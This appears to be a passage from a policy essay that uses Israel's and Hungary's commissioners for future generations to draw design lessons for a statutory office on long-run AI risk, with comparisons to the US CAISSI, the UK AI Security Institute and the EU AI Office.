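A two-thirds rule could produce the lower risk in this example. If one government in four is hostile, as before, and one in five controls two-thirds of the seats, the chance that a government is both is 0.25 × 0.2, or 5 percent, assuming hostility and seat share are unrelated. Any other hostile government would need votes from the opposition, and some of those members may want to keep the office.

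Once one party wins two-thirds of the seats, however, the risk to the office rises from 5 percent back to 25 percent, the chance that the party is hostile. During that parliament, the office is no safer than it would be under an ordinary majority rule.

If every government has two-thirds of the seats, an office's chance of surviving four parliaments goes back to 32 percent. This is close to the situation in Hungary, where every election since 2010 has given the winning side about two-thirds. Parliament could not have foreseen this when it passed the law in 2007.

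The rule is also less strict than its name suggests. In 2010 Hungary's electoral system turned a modest majority of votes into enough parliamentary seats to rewrite the constitution. How well such a safeguard works therefore depends on the voting system as well as on the majority the law requires.

Putting the office in the constitution does not protect it if the same two-thirds majority can amend the constitution, as Rose points out about Hungary. A firm legal basis still helps. All four surviving offices that Rose compared rest on an act of parliament or something stronger, whereas the French council rested on a decree and the British commission on an agreement that, he notes, the governments could change at any time. Among the US agencies Lewis studied, those created by statute were about half as likely to end as those created by executive action.

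In Hungary, requiring consent from somebody the governing party did not control would have made a difference. A second chamber elected in a different way might have provided that check, as might a rule that a change takes effect only after the next election. European Union law came closest to providing one, but only for the data protection commissioner.

### Why no repeal rule can prevent a vacancy

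A rule on repeal does not prevent a post from being left empty, because that requires no vote. Even if Israel's law had required all 120 members of the Knesset to approve a repeal, Itzik could still have let November 2006 pass without naming a successor.

Suppose the example also includes a 15 percent chance in each parliament that the responsible politicians leave the post empty for good, whatever the repeal rule. The office's chance of surviving both risks through one parliament is then 0.75 × 0.85 if an ordinary majority can repeal it, and 0.95 × 0.85 under the stricter rule.

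| | Survives four parliaments | Survives ten parliaments |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary majority, no risk of vacancy | 32% | 6% |
| Stricter rule, no risk of vacancy | 81% | 60% |
| Ordinary majority, 15% risk of vacancy | 17% | 1% |
| Stricter rule, 15% risk of vacancy | 43% | 12% |

The stricter rule still helps, but an office that looked fairly secure now has less than an even chance of lasting 16 years. Making repeal even harder would barely improve this, because even if repeal were impossible, the vacancy risk would limit the chance of surviving four parliaments to 52 percent.

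A strict repeal rule may even make vacancies more likely. A government that can't abolish an office it dislikes has more reason to leave it empty, which also attracts less attention than abolishing it.

Requiring a two-thirds vote of parliament to elect the commissioner creates another problem, because any group with more than a third of the seats can block every candidate. The rule keeps a government from choosing a loyalist alone, but it also makes a vacancy more likely, like the one that lasted several months before Fülöp's election.

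The law can provide for a vacancy by letting the old commissioner stay until a successor starts, having a deputy take over automatically, or letting another body choose the successor once a deadline has passed. Israel's rule on substitutes did not work because the Speaker had to name the substitute too.

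## What do the two cases imply for an office on long-run AI risk?

No country seems to have a commissioner for future generations who works mainly on AI. The nearest equivalents are the government institutes that test advanced AI models. The American institute has already gone without a director, had a tiny budget, and worked under a government that did not want it to publish its findings. The British institute has done much better despite having little legal protection. The Israeli and Hungarian cases suggest some ways to design an office for long-run AI risk, but two small offices with unusual histories are limited evidence.

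### The American testing centre

President Biden's administration founded the AI Safety Institute under a 2023 executive order, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). President Trump revoked the order but kept the institute, and his administration has renamed it twice. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". It is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

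NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the tasks of the centre, a small body that both checks and promotes American AI. The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and tests whether their models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. It also looks for hidden flaws in foreign models and tries to protect American technology from burdensome regulation abroad.

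In July 2026 no act of Congress gave the centre any of these tasks, and no company or other agency was legally required to listen to it, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Congress had given the centre up to $10 million for the year. Transformer's funding figure of about $15 million also counts half of a two-year loan from a federal technology fund.

The centre has also struggled to keep a director. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former researcher at the AI company Anthropic, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of NIST, Arvind Raman, became acting director on top of his main job (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). The centre still had no permanent director in November (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). This vacancy is milder than Israel's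 because the centre has someone who can take decisions.

In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models, Transformer reported. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to two White House officials asking them to allow publication where possible (Senator Budd's office, 2026). The ban isn't complete. NIST has since posted an item on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that came out in August, and is taking comments until February 2027 on draft guidance for measuring how much AI increases what people can do. If the ban mainly covers American models, the centre can warn the public about Chinese AI but not about the models most Americans use.

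Yariv Levin, who led the 2010 repeal in Israel, similarly wanted data from the Knesset's research service but no public advice.

The centre also seems to have little influence on major decisions. In 2026 the administration imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable, two Anthropic models, and delayed OpenAI's GPT 5.6 before approving it. The centre appears to have run tests shortly before Anthropic's models went offline, but Transformer attributes the decision to a struggle for influence among White House staff, cabinet members and business leaders.

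Since then the White House has drawn the centre closer. Two former officials told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a news report that the administration also planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. If the move goes ahead, the centre could lose much of its expertise without any change to its name or formal tasks.

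### Britain's institute and the EU's AI Office

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set up the British institute in 2023 without an act of parliament. Labour kept it after winning the 2024 election and renamed it the AI Security Institute. It has no direct regulatory powers either, but Transformer reports that it has almost six times the American centre's funding and more than three times its staff. ABC News counts only the $10 million the American centre gets from Congress, and puts that at about an eighth of the British budget. Both comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million a year.

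In October 2026 the British government promised the institute another £120 million ($161 million), according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Even spread over four years, the increase alone would be about four times what Congress gives the American centre.

The British institute also seems to have more influence than the American centre. The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published about GPT 5.6, Mythos and Fable list several flaws that the institute found, but none that the centre found. The institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on AI. The AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to him on 29 November 2026, and his office published the letter the next day.

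The influence of the UK's AI Security Institute depends on ministers wanting its advice, much as the Welsh commissioner depends on a sympathetic government. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute's position as delicate while calls for regulation grow.

The European Union's AI Office has a firmer legal basis. The AI Act of 2024 lets the European Commission demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models and require a developer to withdraw one. The Commission can also fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act scheduled these powers to begin in August 2026.

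The EU's AI Act treats the AI Office as a function of the Commission, so the Commission could reorganise the office without losing any powers under the Act. But the Commission also wants European industry to grow, and the office cannot act against a developer if the Commission prefers not to. Hungary's deputy commissioner depends on his superior in much the same way.

### Proposals for a statutory body

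Jay Obernolte, a Republican member of the US House of Representatives, has sponsored several bills on the subject. His AI Security and Innovation Act would put the American centre into law and authorise $20 million a year for it from 2027 to 2032. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

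An authorisation only permits Congress to spend the money, and Congress must still vote the sum each year. The bill therefore makes the centre harder to abolish but does little to protect its budget. Obernolte himself called $20 million "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to provide $100 million, but withdrew it. He also withdrew an amendment to lift a cap on the number of technical experts the centre could hire.

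He and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have drafted a larger bill, the Great American AI Act. The bill would take the centre out of NIST and have it license the private auditors who examine AI companies. A company would have to hire a licensed auditor but could ignore the auditor's recommendations. Some lawmakers would rather move the centre to another department, such as Energy, because the Commerce Department's main purpose is economic growth.

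Obernolte also introduced the FRONTIER Act in July (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). It would require independent audits, reports of serious incidents and assessments of catastrophic risk, with the heaviest duties on the largest developers. But Congress has been slow, and none of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

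These bills would strengthen technical testing, but they would not appoint anyone to speak for future people. *Representation of future generations in United Kingdom policy-making* (2018), by Natalie Jones, Mark O'Brien and Thomas Ryan, begins with catastrophic risks from new technology, then examines how six places, including Israel and Hungary, have represented future people, looking for lessons for England.

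### Where the comparison holds

Testing an AI model more thoroughly takes its developer time and money now. If the extra work prevents a disaster in 2045, the people it saves will probably never know, and many of them are too young to vote today or not yet born. The companies that pay for the testing are few and know what it costs them. One of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors said the Act concerned only a handful of developers. An office on long-run AI risk would therefore face much the same imbalance as a future-generations commissioner.

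However, not all the companies oppose such an office. ABC News reports that OpenAI asked policymakers to give the American centre more money and support. A developer may prefer one competent federal tester to dozens of state regulators, or may want to tell its customers that the government has examined its models. Neither Shoham nor Fülöp seems to have had an ally like this. The support is useful, but an office that relies on it will find it harder to publish a damaging test result.

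Officials have also been as reluctant to share documents about AI as Hungarian officials were to share those about the sale of emission rights. In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing AI models but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the White House later refused to give key documents to the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for them and reached an agreement with the government.

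### Where it breaks down

#### The victims may be today's voters

AI could do serious harm within one parliamentary term, so an AI office may have supporters that a commissioner for future generations lacks. Britain promised its institute more money after OpenAI and Anthropic models were involved in security incidents during testing. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a research organisation, told Transformer that American interest in the centre might also rise suddenly if AI hurt some people.

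Funding that follows a scare tends to go towards preventing a repeat. NIST tells the American centre to focus on "demonstrable risks" and gives cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons as examples. That makes sense for a small team, but nobody can yet demonstrate a risk from systems that do not exist. Fülöp's office mostly received local complaints, but he still assigned some staff to long-term research. A law on AI risk could likewise reserve part of the staff's time for dangers that may be decades away.

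Forecasts of when AI will be able to do most human work range from a few years to several decades, and the best design for the office depends partly on which are right. If the greatest danger comes within five years, starting the office quickly matters more than ensuring it survives until 2060. Hungary's campaigners needed seven years to get their law, and Shoham had only three half-time posts a year and a half into his term. The American and British governments got their institutes running faster by not waiting for legislation, but this also made the institutes easier to close. It would make sense to start the office without a law and pass one soon afterwards.

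#### Companies have the models and many of the experts

Shoham relied on free research from universities, but a university cannot test an unreleased AI model unless the developer provides access. The American centre gets this access through voluntary agreements, which a company may decline to renew. In May the Commerce Department removed a section about the centre's agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI from its website without explaining why.

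Hungary's law is a better template here than Israel's because Fülöp's right to information also covered private companies. That right would probably be more useful to an AI office than his power to sue, because the office cannot decide what to sue over until it has examined the AI model.

The office also has to recruit from a small group of specialists, many of whom have worked for the companies it will test. Transformer attributes Burns's removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic, his former employer. Israel and Hungary both barred recent party politicians from the post, but an AI expert's former employer can be just as controversial.

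#### Security agencies want a part in it

An executive order of June 2026 assigned a small group of American security officials to design secret tests of AI models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, sets the standard and decides which models meet it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). In October, Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force that also includes the vice president and the treasury secretary (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). Britain's institute also has an interim director who came from GCHQ, the country's communications intelligence agency.

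Israel avoided this difficulty by leaving defence out of Shoham's remit and letting ministers withhold documents for reasons of state security. The same exception would exclude much of an AI office's work, because a minister could apply it to almost any test for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

Ministers would sometimes be right to worry, because a detailed account of how a model helped to plan an attack could help an attacker. But this justifies limits only on what the office publishes. The law could give staff with security clearance access to all the test results and let them publish the conclusions without the dangerous details.

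### A small AI risk office under four kinds of pressure

Suppose a country with a parliament of 100 members creates an AI risk commissioner with a five-year term, 30 staff and $15 million a year. Developers must give the office access to their most advanced models before release. Ministers must answer the commissioner's published reports within 60 days, but the commissioner cannot stop a release. These details are invented, although the budget is close to the American centre's.

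A later government dislikes the reports and tries the four methods that ended or weakened earlier offices.

| What the government tries | Safeguard | Would it have helped in Israel? | Would it have helped in Hungary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving the post empty | The commissioner stays until a successor starts | Partly, since Shoham was about to retire | Not in 2012, when Fülöp still held the post |
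| Cutting the budget | Parliament fixes the budget for five years | Not much, since Shoham mainly needed permission to hire | Probably not, since the same majority could change it |
| Merging the office with another | A treaty or other higher law requires an independent office | Only if a court could enforce it | Perhaps, but slowly |
| Repealing the law | Two-thirds of all members must agree | It might have saved the law but not the work | No, since the coalition had two-thirds |

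These answers are guesses about what politicians would have done under different rules. Two cases cannot show how often any of the safeguards works.

#### Vacancy

If Israel's law had kept the commissioner in the post until a successor started, opponents would have needed to win a vote in 2006 to abolish the office. They might have won it, although earlier repeal bills had failed.

Shoham had already begun his pre-retirement leave, so it would have been better if his deputy had taken over automatically. The same rule would have filled the gap of several months in Hungary after Marcel Szabó became a constitutional judge.

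The main drawback is that a bad commissioner may stay for years, because anyone who likes the commissioner has a reason to block every replacement. The law could limit this by letting another body, such as a panel of senior judges, choose a successor after six months.

#### Budget cut

A five-year budget would give the hypothetical office $75 million in advance. A government could still take the money back, but it would have to do so openly rather than just propose a smaller sum in the next annual budget.

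This would not have solved Shoham's main problem, the House Committee's control over hiring. The cap on experts in Obernolte's bill could cause the same problem, so the law should also let the commissioner hire freely within the budget.

A fixed budget may soon be too small. Suppose the office spends its whole $15 million on 20 tests in the first year. If the cost of a test rises by 40 percent a year, it will be about 3.8 times as high by the fifth year (1.4⁴), and the same $15 million will pay for only five tests. Parliament could instead guarantee a minimum budget for five years and add to it when necessary.

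#### Merger

An AI office is probably more likely to face a merger than Shoham's commission was. Its technical experts are useful even to a government that dislikes the office's public reports, so ministers may prefer to move them somewhere less independent. The reported plan to transfer American staff to the White House fits this pattern, but it is only one case.

Hungary's data protection commissioner, András Jóri, was protected by EU law, but the ruling in his favour came more than two years after he lost his post and did not restore him to it. Similar protection would therefore help an AI commissioner mainly by making a government hesitate before changing the office, unless a court could suspend the change quickly.

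The EU's AI Act now requires Hungary's AI authorities to exercise their powers independently. These authorities mainly check whether AI products follow the rules, so the requirement does not create a commissioner for long-run risk. It would be hard to get many governments to agree on a duty written for such a commissioner, and equally hard to correct it later.

#### Repeal

If repeal required two-thirds of all members, opponents of the invented office would need 67 votes. Absent members would in effect count as votes against repeal, which matters when few people care about an office. In Israel, repeal would have needed 80 votes out of 120. Members might not have made that effort in 2010 to remove a law nobody was using, but keeping the law would not have brought back the commissioner.

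The rule would also make it harder to replace a badly designed office. Even some of the commission's defenders thought its law needed a review. One compromise is to let an ordinary majority amend the law but delay any repeal until after the next election. In Hungary this would have protected Fülöp's office from repeal until the 2014 election, but the same coalition won again and could then have repealed the law.

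### Should the office be able to stop a release?

The hypothetical commissioner for AI risk can only advise. Israel and Hungary provide little evidence on whether that limit is wise, because neither country's commissioner had a real veto and their legal powers explain little of what happened to them. The choice of powers has to rest mainly on what is different about AI.

The best argument for a blocking power is that some releases cannot be undone. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), anyone can copy them and nobody can recall every copy, so a critical report a month later would be of little use. Hungary's parliament gave Fülöp his extra powers for a similar reason.

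Mistaken warnings are the main difficulty. Suppose 5 of every 100 new models are dangerous, and the office's tests identify 80 percent of the dangerous ones but also flag 10 percent of the safe ones.

- Dangerous models that the office stops: 5 × 0.80 = 4
- Safe models that it stops by mistake: 95 × 0.10 = 9.5

In these invented figures, about 70 percent of the models that the office stops are safe, even though its tests are fairly good. Stopping all of them may still be right if one dangerous release would do far more harm than nine or ten delays. But a veto could quickly make enemies for the office, because every company whose safe model was stopped could complain to a minister, and the office could rarely prove that it had prevented a disaster.

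The power to delay a release briefly seems more sensible than either a veto or advice alone. The commissioner could delay a release once, for up to 30 days, and would have to publish reasons that the company could challenge in court. A minister would then decide whether to extend the delay, and would have to publicly explain any decision to overrule the commissioner. The elected government would keep the final say, which answers part of Levin's objection to unelected officials. The fixed limit would also prevent arguments over how long a delay could last, a question the Israeli law left open.

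The American order already contains a similar period. It asks developers of the most capable models to give the government access for up to 30 days before first releasing them to selected partners. But developers take part voluntarily, and a company under pressure from competitors may decide it can't wait.

Developers would lose a month's head start under a hold, and a minister could still override every warning. But the administration itself was willing to delay the release of GPT 5.6, and a formal hold would have made the centre's technical findings part of that decision.

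### How much independence is too much?

The safeguards above would also protect an office that had the wrong priorities. In 2000, the sponsors of Israel's commissioner used the Millennium Bug as their example of poor foresight, and AI risk may change faster than anything on their list. An office could spend years preparing for the wrong danger while its law prevented parliament from redirecting it. In the United States, a rule strong enough to preserve the original 2023 mandate could also preserve the present one, including the task of resisting foreign regulation.

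The best response is to give the commissioner and the right to publish stronger protection than the list of risks. Parliament could then change the list by an ordinary majority, but could not dismiss the commissioner for an unwelcome report. A hostile majority could still reduce the list to trivial matters, but it would have to do so in public, and the commissioner could criticise the change.

An office that is independent of politicians can still be influenced by companies or security agencies. Its staff may hope to work for the companies they test, and may learn most of what they know from company researchers. Banning staff from taking such jobs for two years after they leave would reduce the temptation to favour those companies, but would also deter some of the experts the office needs. Publishing staff members' previous employers and financial interests would deter fewer people but do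 less to prevent favouritism.

The secret American tests show the difficulty with security agencies. In a Federation of American Scientists proposal, Mingyan Liu objects that nobody outside the National Security Agency can correct its mistakes when it both sets and applies the standard. She would add assessors from research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which work for the government and do not depend on developers' money. This would cause some delay, which she considers manageable because the centres already have secure facilities and the necessary staff. But the centres also have contracts with the Defense Department, so they would be more independent of developers than of the security establishment.

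Strong insulation may also make an office slow to adapt. A law that defined an advanced model by its size or the computing power used to train it could soon miss smaller models with the same abilities. The office should be able to revise its own tests and definitions, provided it publishes and explains the changes. Without that duty, critics could fairly complain that an unelected body was extending its own powers.

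The hardest objection to answer is that an independent office may have less influence. Britain's institute works closely with ministers and seems to have achieved more than its American counterpart. ABC News reports that some people think moving the American centre closer to the White House could bring it more attention and money. Shoham had a clearer legal position than the British institute, but some members of the Knesset hardly used his advice.

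Working closely with the government helps an office only while the government wants its advice. The American centre became more involved with the White House in 2026, but in the same year it lost a director after four days and had to stop publishing most of its assessments. An AI office could still work with ministers every day if they could not suppress its conclusions. For example, the law could give ministers 30 days to ask for the removal of dangerous technical details, let a judge with security clearance settle any dispute, and require the office to publish the rest.
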